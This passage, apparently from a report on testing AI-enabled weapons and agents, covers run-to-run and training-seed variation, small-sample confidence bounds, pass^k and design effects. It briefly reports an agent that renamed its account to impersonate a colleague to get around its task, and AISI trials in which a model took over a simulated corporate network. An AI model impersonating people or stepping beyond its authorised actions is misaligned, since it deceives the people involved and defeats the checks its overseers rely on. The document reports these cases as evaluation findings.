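### How far these results apply to weapons

A programming agent has no guidance loop to pull it back toward a target. It mostly chooses between separate courses of action, so its runs resemble the flights around the tree rather than those that guidance brings together. The percentages above are therefore a poor guide to how an interceptor behaves in its last seconds. They are more relevant to a language model that plans a mission, assigns targets to vehicles or decides which sensor to use, because it also chooses between separate actions and reads the results.

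The software experiments leave out most of what varies on a range. Khanal and colleagues gave each run a fresh copy of its files, and only the web-research tasks involved a changing environment. The variation they measured comes largely from the agent itself. A fielded planner would also face variation from the range, where conditions such as wind cannot be reset between runs. However, developers can restrict a military planner to a short list of actions, which removes many of the points where a general programming agent's runs can diverge.

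Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant when a person reviews its work, but unacceptable when its output is the final action. The same measured success rate could therefore be adequate for a planning aid whose proposals an officer checks and too low for an interceptor that completes its attack alone.

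### Different paths to the same result

Not every difference between runs matters. Hydari and Iqbal distinguish among variation in a model's text, in the agent's actions, and in the final outcome. From one run to the next, a planner may word its reasoning differently and issue the same command, or issue different commands and complete the same mission. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also distinguishes between the types of action an agent takes and the order in which it takes them. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were considerably more consistent in the types than in the order, which they call "what but not when".

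A test that checks the path will fail some runs that hit the target. Suppose the test card requires the interceptor to pass to the left of a tree line because it did so in rehearsal. In the trials, it goes left 60% of the time and right the rest, and it hits the target on 95% of flights by either route (these figures are invented). If success requires both a hit and the expected route, the interceptor succeeds on 57% of flights and would fail a test with an 80% threshold. Two flights would take the same route only 52% of the time but have the same result, hit or miss, 90% of the time.

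Some evidence suggests that an early difference in path only weakly predicts the result. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* found that 60% of first divergences came within the first two steps, and it proposes comparing those steps with a reference run as a low-overhead monitor. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), which ran four models ten times on each of 100 tasks, tested whether agreement at the second step predicted a correct final answer. Depending on the model, this measure ranked a correct task above an incorrect one 49% to 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Agreement among the final answers did better, at 62% to 78%. A monitor of early steps would detect that runs differ, but it would also flag many runs that were going to succeed.

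Testers cannot ignore the path altogether. An interceptor that crosses the spectators' area does not pass, even if it then hits its target. A fighter has to jam a radar before coming within its range, although it may not matter whether the fighter refuels before or after joining its formation. Wang and colleagues say a run completes its task in compliance with the rules if it reaches the goal, takes only authorized actions and keeps the required conditions throughout. A test plan that uses this definition sets limits on the path and leaves the agent free within them.

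One case Wang and colleagues describe shows why the limits are necessary. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some files. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited for an answer until the run ended. If that person had replied with the location, a check of the outcome alone could have recorded a success. A list of forbidden actions might not have helped either, because few people would think to forbid renaming the account. A list of permitted actions would have caught it, but would also fail an agent that found a sensible solution nobody foresaw.

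## Variation between training runs

The same interceptor can behave differently from one flight to the next. Two interceptors can also differ before takeoff if the developer retrained the model between building them, because training is partly random even when the program and data stay the same.

### What is random in training

A model starts with random parameters, which engineers also call weights. After each small batch of examples, the training program works out how the error would change if each weight rose slightly, a quantity called the gradient, and adjusts the weights by the rule

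new weight = old weight − step size × gradient.

A long training run repeats this step 100,000 times or more. Each step starts from the weights the last one produced, so a small early difference can lead to a very different set of weights.

*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) lists the choices that training programs usually make at random: the starting weights, the order of the examples, and small alterations to the examples that effectively enlarge a limited data set. Setting a seed fixes all of these but not the parallel arithmetic, because training can involve GPU operations whose result depends on which core finishes first. Developers can switch to deterministic versions of these operations, which slowed training by about 15% in the 2021 tests. The error from one operation is tiny, but errors accumulate. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on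 reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) describes 1,000 training runs of a small network that differed only in this arithmetic and ended with 1,000 different sets of weights.

Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, measured how much each source of variation contributes to churn, the share of test cases on which two models give different answers. They trained a small image classifier five times in each set-up, and its accuracy was always close to 91.7%. On a CPU with nothing held constant, two runs disagreed on 8.0% of the pictures. Using the same starting weights reduced churn to 5.7%, while using only the same data order hardly changed it from 8.0%. With both held constant, churn fell to zero on the CPU but only to 3.7% on a GPU.

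In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, Morin and Willetts (2020) attributed nearly 74% of the spread in their models' average accuracy to the GPU, because the standard deviation was 0.02 with fixed seeds and 0.027 with different seeds. However, the GPU's share should be calculated from variances, since standard deviations do not add, and this gives about 55%.

### Underspecification

Training data usually don't fully determine a model's behavior, so some of that behavior depends on chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that score equally well on held-out data, meaning data of the same kind as the training data but not used in training.

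An epidemic is one example. Early on, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/*D*, where β is the rate of transmission and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. Only that difference can be estimated from the first weeks of data. For example, two invented pairs of values, β = 0.35 per day with *D* = 10 and β = 0.5 per day with *D* = 4, both give a growth rate of 0.25 per day and fit the early data equally well. But the first pair leads to a peak with 36% of the population infected at once, and the second to a peak of 15%. The pair that a fitting program returns depends on the value of *D* it starts from.

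If most of a drone classifier's training pictures show drones against clear sky, one trained model may rely on the drone's outline and another on any dark spot against an even background. Both would score well on held-out pictures of the same kind, but only the model that relies on the outline would recognize drones in front of trees.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from the case in which the training data reward the wrong cue. If every drone picture came from the same test range, for instance, a model could do best by recognizing the range, and every retrained model would probably have the same fault. With underspecification, the fault appears in some training runs and not in others.

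D'Amour and colleagues measured the effect by training 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in their seeds. The copies' accuracy on the usual test set averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a copy's score on the usual set poorly predicted its score on the pixelated one. Any two copies disagreed on 16% of the ordinary pictures and 51% of a collection that shows objects in unusual settings. Copies of a larger model trained on far more data disagreed on 6% and 25%, respectively.

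The extra spread varied by condition. All 50 copies did badly on pixelated pictures, averaging 20%, so a tester would have rejected any of them for that condition. On over-bright pictures they averaged 61%, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. The larger model had a wide spread of 1.9 points on low-contrast pictures, where it performed at a more useful level, averaging 46%.

A medical case from the same study is closer to that of a weapon that gets a new camera. Ten copies of a model for diagnosing eye disease differed more on pictures from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Two copies' confidence scores meant nearly the same thing on the four familiar cameras but different things on the new one.

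Researchers had noticed the problem earlier in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Bhojanapalli and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis by Henderson and colleagues, which found that the performance of some methods depended on the training seed. A reinforcement learner's actions determine which situations it learns from, so an unlucky start can also leave it with worse training data. Average performance in image classification was fairly stable by comparison.

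### Steady averages and changed decisions

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 confirm that average scores often vary very little between training runs. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) reports that a robot-control model succeeded in 98.15%, 98.00% and 98.25% of simulated tasks across three independent training runs. In *NIF* (2026), two detectors for aerial images, each trained with four seeds, had scores with standard deviations of about 0.1 points or less. In *HIVE-Bench* (2026), three of four robot-control models had standard deviations of about 1 point or less over three seeds, but the fourth ranged from 28.2% to 32.3%.

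The averages can be far less stable when a developer adapts a model to an unfamiliar kind of picture. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) retrained detectors on eight collections, using three random seeds for each. On a thermal-camera collection, the scores were 16.55, 16.96 and 7.00 out of 100. Across the eight collections, the standard deviation averaged 28% of the mean score. A military developer with few pictures of an enemy's newest drone may see similar variation.

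Training runs with similar average accuracy can still differ on many individual answers. In Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, an older language model learned to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. Five training runs scored close to 92.0%, but two runs gave the same answer on only 96% of the questions. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy averaged 70% and two runs agreed on 72% of answers.

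van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained small language models from scratch with ten seeds at each of five sizes. They describe training as largely stable, and only two of the 50 runs had outlying accuracy. Agreement on individual multiple-choice answers was only moderate, at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5. Kappa corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

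With four options chosen equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means two models pick the same answer about 62% of the time. Much larger models may agree more. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models with different seeds diverge during training, and that larger models then converge again faster, while small ones never do.

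Accuracy limits churn, because two models can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Two models that are each 99% accurate can disagree on at most 2% of cases. Churn is usually lower than this limit. According to one theoretical result, it is about equal to the error rate of a single model if the models' confidence is accurate on average. Bhojanapalli and colleagues' classifiers closely match this result, with 8.0% churn and an 8.3% error rate. In Zhou and colleagues' question task and D'Amour and colleagues' two sets of classifiers, churn was between 46% and 66% of the error rate.

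The largest of these studies is Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. For each of 20 combinations of medical image collection and model type, they trained 50 models that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. Statistical tests could not distinguish 998 of the 1,000 models from the best in their group by accuracy. Yet the diagnosis depended on the choice of model for between 1.2% and 50% of the cases. This measure is stricter than churn because it counts a case if even one of the 50 models gives a different diagnosis. The tests also had little power on the smaller collections, where they failed to distinguish models that differed by as much as 16 points in measured accuracy.

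Variation between training runs can affect physical robot trials. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained a robot-control model called SmolVLA four times on the same 200 demonstrations of picking up a ball and dropping it in a basket. The four models' errors on held-out demonstrations were within about 1% of each other, but on the real arm the models started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 out of 10 attempts, respectively. This difference could not have shown up in the held-out data, because the person giving the demonstrations always moved the arm.

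This is a small study by one author, with one arm and one task. Across all the amounts of training data he tried, the differences between SmolVLA seeds were only modestly larger than chance would produce (*p* = 0.04), and those between seeds of another model type were within the range expected by chance. One of his comparisons shows how retraining can mislead developers. Two models retrained with an added averaging step started in 12 of 20 attempts, against 2 of 20 for their predecessors, but he could not tell whether the averaging or random variation between training runs caused the difference.

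### Passing and failing the same trial

A trial tests one of the many sets of weights that the same training procedure could have produced, and its result applies to those weights. In an invented example, a developer trains a drone classifier, build A, and later retrains it on the same data with a new random seed to get build B. Both builds classify the same 1,000 saved images and get 900 right.

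| Background | Pictures | Build A right | Right in A, wrong in B | Wrong in A, right in B | Build B right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sky | 900 | 820 | 25 | 45 | 840 |
| Trees | 100 | 80 | 25 | 5 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 50 | 50 | 900 |

Churn is 10%, and build B is wrong on 50 (5.6%) of the 900 pictures that build A got right. If build A passed ten trials that each depended on one of those 900 pictures, build B would have a 44% chance of failing at least one.

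Build B does worse in front of trees, where it is wrong on 25 of the 80 pictures that build A got right. If a test event at a wooded range requires eight hits in ten launches, and each launch succeeds as often as the classifier is right on these pictures, build A has a 68% chance of passing and build B has a 17% chance. Reporting only average accuracy would hide this difference, because the two builds have the same average.

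### What testers can do about it

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, in force since December 2024, tells operational testers to consider that the same training inputs may produce different models across training runs. It doesn't specify how many runs to compare or how much difference is acceptable, and it excludes reinforcement learning, where researchers noticed this variation early.

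The same passage also allows developers to repeat the training until the model reaches the required performance, so a model can pass by luck. As an invented example, suppose the requirement is 90% and every trained model has a true accuracy of 88%. Each model still has about a 9% chance of scoring at least 90% on a fresh set of 500 pictures, and the chance that at least one of ten models passes is more than 60%. Lockfisch and colleagues likewise found that a model's score on the data used to select it was a poor guide to its score on other data. Testers can guard against this by scoring the chosen model once on pictures that the developer has never seen.

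The easiest way to follow the manual's instruction is to freeze the weights. Testers can record a digital fingerprint of the weights file before the event, and the program office can check every fielded copy against it. The test result then applies to the weights soldiers receive, although converting them for a different onboard computer can still change some of the classifier's decisions. Freezing stops being practical when the enemy changes its drones and the classifier has to learn the new ones.

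A developer could also make the training itself repeatable by fixing the seed and using deterministic arithmetic. An auditor could then rebuild the tested weights from the data and confirm where they came from. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that this works only on the same type of GPU, and that models trained on different types can have similar accuracy but very different predictions. Repeatable training also doesn't improve the weights, since a seed that happens to produce a poor model will produce the same model every time.

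When the weights do change, testers can run the old and new builds on the same saved pictures, including those that the interceptor's camera recorded during the original trials, and list every picture that the old build got right and the new one gets wrong. In the example, the list would have 50 pictures, half of them showing the target in front of trees, and the crew would know which intercepts to fly again. The comparison needs no range time, but the program has to keep the old weights.

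Saved pictures show only the situations that the earlier system or a human operator got into, a limit that Cowling's robot arm illustrates. If the new build turns the interceptor a different way, it will see things that nobody recorded, and a comparison on old pictures can't show how it will respond. Simulation can cover some of this, but a few new flights are still necessary.

Whether testers should also ask for models trained from several seeds is more debatable. If the armed forces will field only one set of weights, the performance of the others is irrelevant to its success rate, and the money might be better spent on more trials of the fielded model. But comparing the models shows where behavior depends on the seed. If ten models give the same results for drones in front of clear sky but different results for drones in front of trees, testers can concentrate their trials on the drones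 in front of trees. For a program that retrains every few months, the spread between seeds also indicates how much of the evidence from one event is likely to still apply after the next retraining.

Two or three seeds may not be enough to show how much training runs vary. *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* (2026) retrained a small detector with three seeds and found that scores on one measure were near 0.38, with a standard deviation of 0.003. Two more seeds scored 0.326 and 0.359, which raised the standard deviation to 0.025. If one training run in five produces a poor model, there is a 51% chance that three runs will include no poor model and an 11% chance that ten runs will include none. Ten training runs of a small detector may cost less than a single day on a range, but even a second run of a large language model may be too expensive.

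Models trained with different seeds can agree and still be wrong. Lockfisch and colleagues found cases that all 50 models in a group misdiagnosed in the same way. They recommend combining several models and referring a case to a human expert when too few of them agree. This improved both accuracy and stability, but it would not catch errors that all the models share. On an interceptor, several models would also have to share one small computer, and there is no time to consult a person in the last second of flight.

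## What one trial, or a few, can prove

Freezing the weights ensures that soldiers receive the build that was tested. The testers still have to find out how often that build succeeds, usually from only a few trials. If every trial has the same chance of success and no trial affects another, they can use simple arithmetic to work out how much those trials prove, which is less than most people expect. Trials of learned systems often break both conditions, and repeating a trial then proves even less.

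### A record without failures

If each of *n* trials succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of exactly *k* successes follows the binomial formula

P(*k*) = [*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] · *p*ᵏ · (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

For a record without failures, *k* equals *n* and the formula reduces to *p*ⁿ.

Suppose an interceptor hits in its only trial. A weapon with a 5% success rate would do the same one time in twenty. Statisticians conventionally reject a success rate if it would produce such a good result less than 5% of the time, so a single hit rules out only rates below 5%. They call 5% the lower bound at 95% confidence. Three hits in three trials raise the bound to 37%, because 0.37³ is about 0.05.

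| Successes in a row | Lower bound at 95% confidence | Lower bound at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 3 | 37% | 58% |
| 5 | 55% | 72% |
| 10 | 74% | 85% |
| 16 | 83% | 90% |
| 29 | 90% | 95% |
| 59 | 95% | 97% |

THAAD's 16 intercepts in 16 attempts therefore support a success rate of at least 83% at 95% confidence. Solving the same equation for the number of trials gives the size of test that a required success rate *R* calls for:

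*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(*R*).

To show with 95% confidence that a weapon hits at least 90% of the time, testers need 29 trials without a miss. They need 59 to show a hit rate of 95% and 299 to show 99%. If the plan allows one miss, the 90% requirement takes 46 trials. Sequential tests, which stop once the result is clear, and evidence from simulation can reduce the number of live trials.

*Reliability-Confidence Combinations for Small-Sample Tests of Aerospace Ordnance Items* (Benedict, 1968) traces the method to engineers at Western Electric and Bell Telephone in the 1920s, who used small samples to check whether a new shipment of parts was as good as earlier ones. They already knew roughly what to expect. Benedict, who worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, had to judge single-shot ordnance parts with no such history. He pointed out that five successes in five tests support many claims at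 once: a success rate of at least 99% with 5% confidence, at least 80% with 67% confidence, or at least 50% with 97% confidence, so a success rate quoted without its confidence level means very little.

Benedict also calculated the expected success rate after *n* successes and no failures, assuming that every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely beforehand. It is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2), or two in three after a single success. After eight successes in eight trials it is 90%, but there is still a 39% chance that more than one in ten parts is bad and a 14% chance that more than one in five is.

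Engineers can object that a pass/fail score ignores most of what they measure. Benedict estimated that showing 99.9% reliability at 70% confidence takes about 1,200 pass/fail tests, but that about six might be enough if engineers measure a continuous quantity and assume the shape of its distribution. He warned that an assumed distribution could be grossly misleading at the extremes. This risk is greater for a learned system, whose score can jump when the input image shifts by two pixels. For the airframe and motor, measured values are still better evidence than pass/fail results.

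### Passing bad systems and failing good ones

Suppose a test requires three hits in three trials. An interceptor that hits 70% of the time has a 34% chance of passing, since 0.7³ is about 0.34, and one that hits 95% of the time has a 14% chance of failing. Testers call the chance of accepting a system that falls short the consumer's risk, and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. Test planners often set both risks at about 20%, according to *Information Technology (IT) System Reliability and Availability Testing* (Roltsch, 2025).

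An operating characteristic curve plots the chance of passing a test against the system's true success rate. Each column below gives points on the curve for one pass rule.

| True success rate | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 | At least 8 of 10 | 29 of 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 70% | 70% | 34% | 38% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 80% | 51% | 68% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 93% | 5% |
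| 95% | 95% | 86% | 99% | 23% |
| 99% | 99% | 97% | over 99.9% | 75% |

An ideal test would pass every weapon that meets the required success rate and fail every weapon that doesn't. With a single trial, a weapon's chance of passing equals its true success rate, so a weapon that works half the time passes half the time. Requiring 29 hits in 29 trials protects the buyer from unreliable weapons, but a weapon with a 95% success rate fails that test more than three times in four.

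Testers can make the curve steeper only by running more trials and allowing some failures. To tell a 70% system from a 90% system with both risks at 20% or less, they need at least 14 trials and can allow up to two failures, which puts each risk at 16%. Telling 90% from 95% takes roughly 80 trials.

NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the curve for a larger test, which accepts a lot if no more than 3 of 52 items are defective. A lot with 1% defects passes 99.8% of the time, one with 5% passes 74% and one with 10% passes 22%. Planners normally start by choosing a defect rate that should nearly always pass and one that should seldom pass, then solve for the number of items to test and the number of failures allowed.

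Many programs use rules of thumb instead. One is to test for three times the required time between failures. *DOT&E Reliability Course* (Avery, Bell and colleagues, 2016), taught to staff of the defense department's operational test office, advises against this rule for equipment that has to run for a long time between failures. At the customary 80% confidence, such a test allows one failure, and equipment twice as reliable as required fails it 45% of the time. This producer's risk is lower if the developer aims higher. It is about 26% in Roltsch's example, where the developer aims for three times the minimum and the test has almost the same length relative to that minimum.

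Avery and colleagues concede that many operational tests are too small to assess the requirement statistically, but add that testers can recognize a system far below its requirement with much less testing. If an interceptor is required to hit 90% of the time and misses in two of its first three trials, it is fairly certain to be below the requirement, because an interceptor that met it would miss at least twice in three trials less than 3% of the time. A few trials can therefore reject a bad weapon with some confidence, but confirming that a weapon is good takes many more.

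The error rates also apply only if the program gets one chance. If it can retest after a failure, a 70% system has a 72% chance of passing the three-hit test at least once in three events, even without any improvement.

### Ten attempts on one network

Repeated tests of a software agent can reveal a capability that a single attempt might miss. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so.

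If AISI had made only one attempt, it would most likely have reported that the model could not complete the attack, because seven of the ten attempts fell short. If that attempt had been one of the three successes, it would have reported that the model could. Even ten attempts leave the success rate uncertain, because the exact 95% interval for 3 successes in 10 runs is 7% to 65%. The interval excludes rates so low that ten runs would produce three or more successes less than 2.5% of the time, and rates so high that they would produce three or fewer less than 2.5% of the time.

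AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, for which the exact interval is 26% to 88%, overlapping widely with the earlier version's interval. If both versions had the same success rate, the newer one would do at least this much better by luck about 18% of the time, given nine successes in the 20 attempts combined. AISI also had other evidence of improvement, since the newer version solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version had never solved it.

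If AISI had made only one attempt with each version, drawn at random from that version's ten recorded attempts, the newer version would have succeeded and the older one failed 42% of the time. Both would have had the same result 46% of the time, and only the older version would have succeeded the other 12% of the time.

A record of no successes needs the same caution. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not finish the network in any of its ten attempts, but a model with a 10% chance of finishing each attempt would fail all ten 35% of the time. Step counts are better for comparing the models than finishes are, because a pass/fail score treats a run that stops at step 31 the same as one that stops at step 2. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and Opus 4.6 completed 16.

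All ten attempts were on the same network, so they are ten repeats of one condition. AISI points out that the range has no active defenders and that the model faces no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. A success rate measured there does not apply to other networks, and an interval calculated from the ten attempts does not measure how much the rate would vary between networks.

### Two interceptors with the same success rate

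The same limit applies when a crew flies one intercept several times. In a hypothetical example, two interceptors face ten equally common field conditions. The patchy interceptor always hits in eight conditions and always misses in the other two, where a tree line stands behind the target. The steady interceptor hits 80% of the time in every condition. Both have an overall success rate of 80%.

The testers pick a condition at random and fly it three times. The patchy interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting all three times, because its result is the same every time it flies the same condition. The steady interceptor has a 51% chance (0.8³). If the testers fly three different conditions instead, the patchy interceptor's chance of three hits falls to 47%, and the steady one's stays at 51%.

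The consumer's risk of a small test depends on how the testers choose their conditions. A system with a 70% chance of hitting in every condition passes the three-hit test 34% of the time. A system that always hits in 70% of conditions and always misses in the rest passes 70% of the time when all three flights are under one condition, so the three flights protect the buyer no better than one would.

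Neither interceptor is better for every purpose. Firing a second steady interceptor raises the chance of a hit, but firing a second patchy one adds nothing, because it misses whenever the first does. But a commander who knows that the patchy interceptor fails in front of trees can use it elsewhere and rely on it completely. The commander can know this only if someone has tested the interceptor in front of trees.

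### Requiring every run to succeed

The chance that *k* runs under one randomly chosen condition all succeed is a useful measure in its own right, and software researchers call it pass^k. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced it for customer-service agents that have to handle the same request properly every time. If a condition had *n* trials and *c* of them succeeded, their estimate for that condition is the share of all possible groups of *k* trials that contain only successes:

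[*c* choose *k*] / [*n* choose *k*],

which testers then average over the conditions. With 8 successes in 10 trials, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain only successes, so the estimate is 47%. Cubing the observed success rate gives 51%, and Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that this shortcut is too high on average because it counts the same run more than once. The estimate also requires at least *k* trials per condition, so a plan with one trial per condition cannot produce it.

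Comparing the chance that all *k* runs succeed with the average success rate shows how much a system's reliability varies with conditions. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when conditions differ, this chance is at least as large as the average success rate raised to the power *k*, and recommends investigating any large gap before treating repeats as independent. In Yao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved a task eight times in a row only 2% of the time. The measured figure was about 25%, because the agent was far more dependable on some tasks than on others. The programming agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues varied even more between problems. It solved 34% of them on a typical attempt and 16% on all five attempts, whereas equal difficulty would have given less than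 0.5% on all five.

Newer models still differ in how consistently they repeat a success. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking work, gave each model eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. In one setting, a Gemini model solved 19 tasks at least once but none all eight times. An Opus model solved 17 at least once and six all eight times. Someone who can retry until an attempt works might prefer the Gemini model, but a weapon's buyer would care more about how many tasks a model solves every time.

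Milletarì and Kundu compared a language model before and after further training on business tasks. The training raised the average success rate in all five groups of tasks, in one of them from 48% to 62%, but the chance of solving a task at least once in five attempts did not rise significantly overall. They suggest that the training mainly made the model succeed more consistently on tasks it could already solve. On a test range, one trial per condition might not reveal such an improvement.

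*Bank-World* also notes that the measure predicts future runs only if the attempts are independent once the task and set-up are fixed. Range trials may not be independent, because the operator remembers the last flight and dust from one launch is still in the air for the next.

### What repeated trials are worth

Testers can work out how much a repeat adds by splitting the variation in two. Let *B* be the variance of the true success rate between conditions, and let *W* be the average of *p*(1 − *p*) within conditions, which is the variation from one run to the next. The share of the total that lies between conditions is the intraclass correlation,

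ρ = *B* / (*B* + *W*).

The value of ρ is 1 for the patchy interceptor and 0 for the steady one. An interceptor that always hits in two-thirds of conditions and hits 40% of the time in the rest also has an 80% success rate, and its ρ is 0.5.

Now suppose testers fly *m* trials in each condition, for *n* trials in all. Milletarì and Kundu derive the variance of the average success rate, which in this notation is

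(*W* + *mB*) / *n*.

If all *n* trials were independent, each under its own randomly chosen condition, the variance would be (*W* + *B*) / *n*. Dividing one by the other gives 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, the factor by which repeats inflate the variance. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces this factor, the design effect, to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys that question several people in each neighborhood. Neighbors tend to be alike, so ten of them tell a pollster less than ten people from different places. The number of independent trials that would be equally informative is the effective sample size:

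*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

Five conditions with ten flights each make 50 trials. If ρ, the correlation between flights under the same condition, is 0.5, they are equivalent to 50 / 5.5, or about 9, independent trials. More flights under the same five conditions would hardly help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of conditions divided by ρ, which is 10 here. If all 50 flights hit, a tester who treated them as independent would claim a success rate of at least 94% at 95% confidence, but nine hits in nine independent trials support a claim of only about 72%.

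Milletarì and Kundu simulate 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each. Treating the 400 attempts as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for the average success rate, but the correct calculation gave 7.3 points. The way they drew the success rates made ρ, the correlation between attempts at the same task, about one-third, so the 400 attempts were worth roughly 55 independent ones.

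*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured ρ for real language models by having them judge the same items ten times each. The correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93, depending on the model and the prompt, so ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. A flying interceptor receives a new picture each time, while these models reread identical text, so its ρ may well be lower, but nobody can know without repeating some flights.

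### Repeating a condition or adding a new one

With a fixed number of trials, *m* = 1 gives the smallest variance. Testers who want the average success rate over all the conditions that soldiers will meet should therefore fly each trial under a different condition, if changing conditions costs nothing. It usually does cost something, because the crew has to move the target, wait for the light or drive to another site. Suppose that setting up a condition costs *a* and each launch costs *b*. For a given budget, the most precise estimate then comes from

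*m* = √[(*a* / *b*) · (1 − ρ) / ρ]

launches per condition. If a new condition costs as much as four launches, the best number of launches is six at a ρ of 0.1, two at 0.5 and one at 0.9. With a ρ of 0.5 and a budget worth 60 launches, ten conditions with two launches each are worth about 13 independent trials. Four conditions with ten launches each use almost the same budget and are worth about 7.

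Mythos Preview succeeded every time on AISI's six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, even with a limit on how much text it could process. AISI notes that a larger set might include long tasks that models find harder or easier. More attempts at the same six would not show how models do on other long tasks, and AISI is developing tougher tests.

Repeating a condition is the better choice when the requirement names it. If a contract lists five conditions and the buyer cares about no others, differences between conditions no longer add uncertainty. Milletarì and Kundu note that more attempts can make the estimate for a fixed set of tasks as precise as anyone wants. A safety-critical condition, such as an approach near friendly troops, should also have its own run of 29 or 59 trials, because a good average elsewhere does not make up for failures there.

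Testers also need some repeats to estimate ρ. The simplest way is to fly several conditions twice and count how often the two results disagree. If *d* is the share of pairs that disagree and *p* is the overall success rate, then

ρ ≈ 1 − *d* / [2*p*(1 − *p*)].

Ten pairs with two disagreements and a success rate of 80% give a ρ of about 0.38. With one disagreement ρ would be 0.69, and with three it would be 0.06, so ten pairs provide only a rough estimate. Still, testers could use 30 launches to cover 20 conditions, ten of them twice, and learn something about both the average and the repeatability.

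ρ also depends on the choice of conditions. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes it as a measure of an agent's reliability, but describes it as a function of both the agent's consistency and the difficulty of the tasks. Adding a condition in which no interceptor could hit raises ρ without making the interceptor any more consistent, so a program should not compare values of ρ from two events with different conditions.

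Testers can easily run dozens of repeats on a language model that answers questions or drafts plans. O’Brien (2025), in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, describes giving the model the same prompt repeatedly and scoring each answer as successful or not. She expects simple tasks, such as defining a word, to be consistently right or wrong, and harder ones, such as summarizing, to vary more. If she is right, repeating simple prompts adds little, and testers should try a wider range of them instead.

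These formulas assume that the tested conditions are a random sample of field conditions. Test planners usually choose conditions for other reasons, such as which range is free or which weather is safe to fly in. Milletarì and Kundu warn that no number of attempts can correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. If an interceptor has been tested only on targets against blue sky, another hundred such launches will not show how often it loses a target in front of trees.

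## Scoring conferences and failures that cannot be reproduced

Every success rate depends on a count of successes and failures, and a scoring conference decides the disputed cases. Its rules work well when a failure has an identifiable cause, but a learned system can miss once, leave no trace of a fault, and hit on the next five attempts.

### Who sits on the conference and what they ask

At a US Army scoring conference, the program manager's office, which runs the weapon's development, reviews the test's incidents one at a time with users, testers and evaluators. The US Army Developmental Test Command's *Test Operations Procedure (TOP) 1-1-030 RAM-D and ILS Analysis* (2008) lists what testers should include in each incident's report: the failed component and its serial number, the operating time so far, the severity of the failure, how the crew noticed it, the repair, and the cause of the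 failure "if available".

The rules for classifying incidents are in a document called the failure definition and scoring criteria. Before the test, test staff are supposed to check that this document covers every kind of failure that could occur. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) notes that programs often write it much later than they should.

A single ruling can change how long a test must run. In the Army procedure's example, equipment that has to show a required average time between failures with 90% confidence must run for 2.3 times that average without failing, or 4.0 times that average if it fails once. For a requirement of 100 hours, a test with one incident takes 230 hours if the incident is not counted as a failure and 400 hours if it is.

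*Failure scoring Procedure*, part of a military specification for cannon, shows how the questions run. The conference does not charge a failure if

- the crew was replacing a part on schedule,
- the malfunction came from ignoring the manuals,
- it came from abuse, an accident or unrealistic operating conditions,
- an inspection or scheduled maintenance caught it early, or
- another failure caused it.

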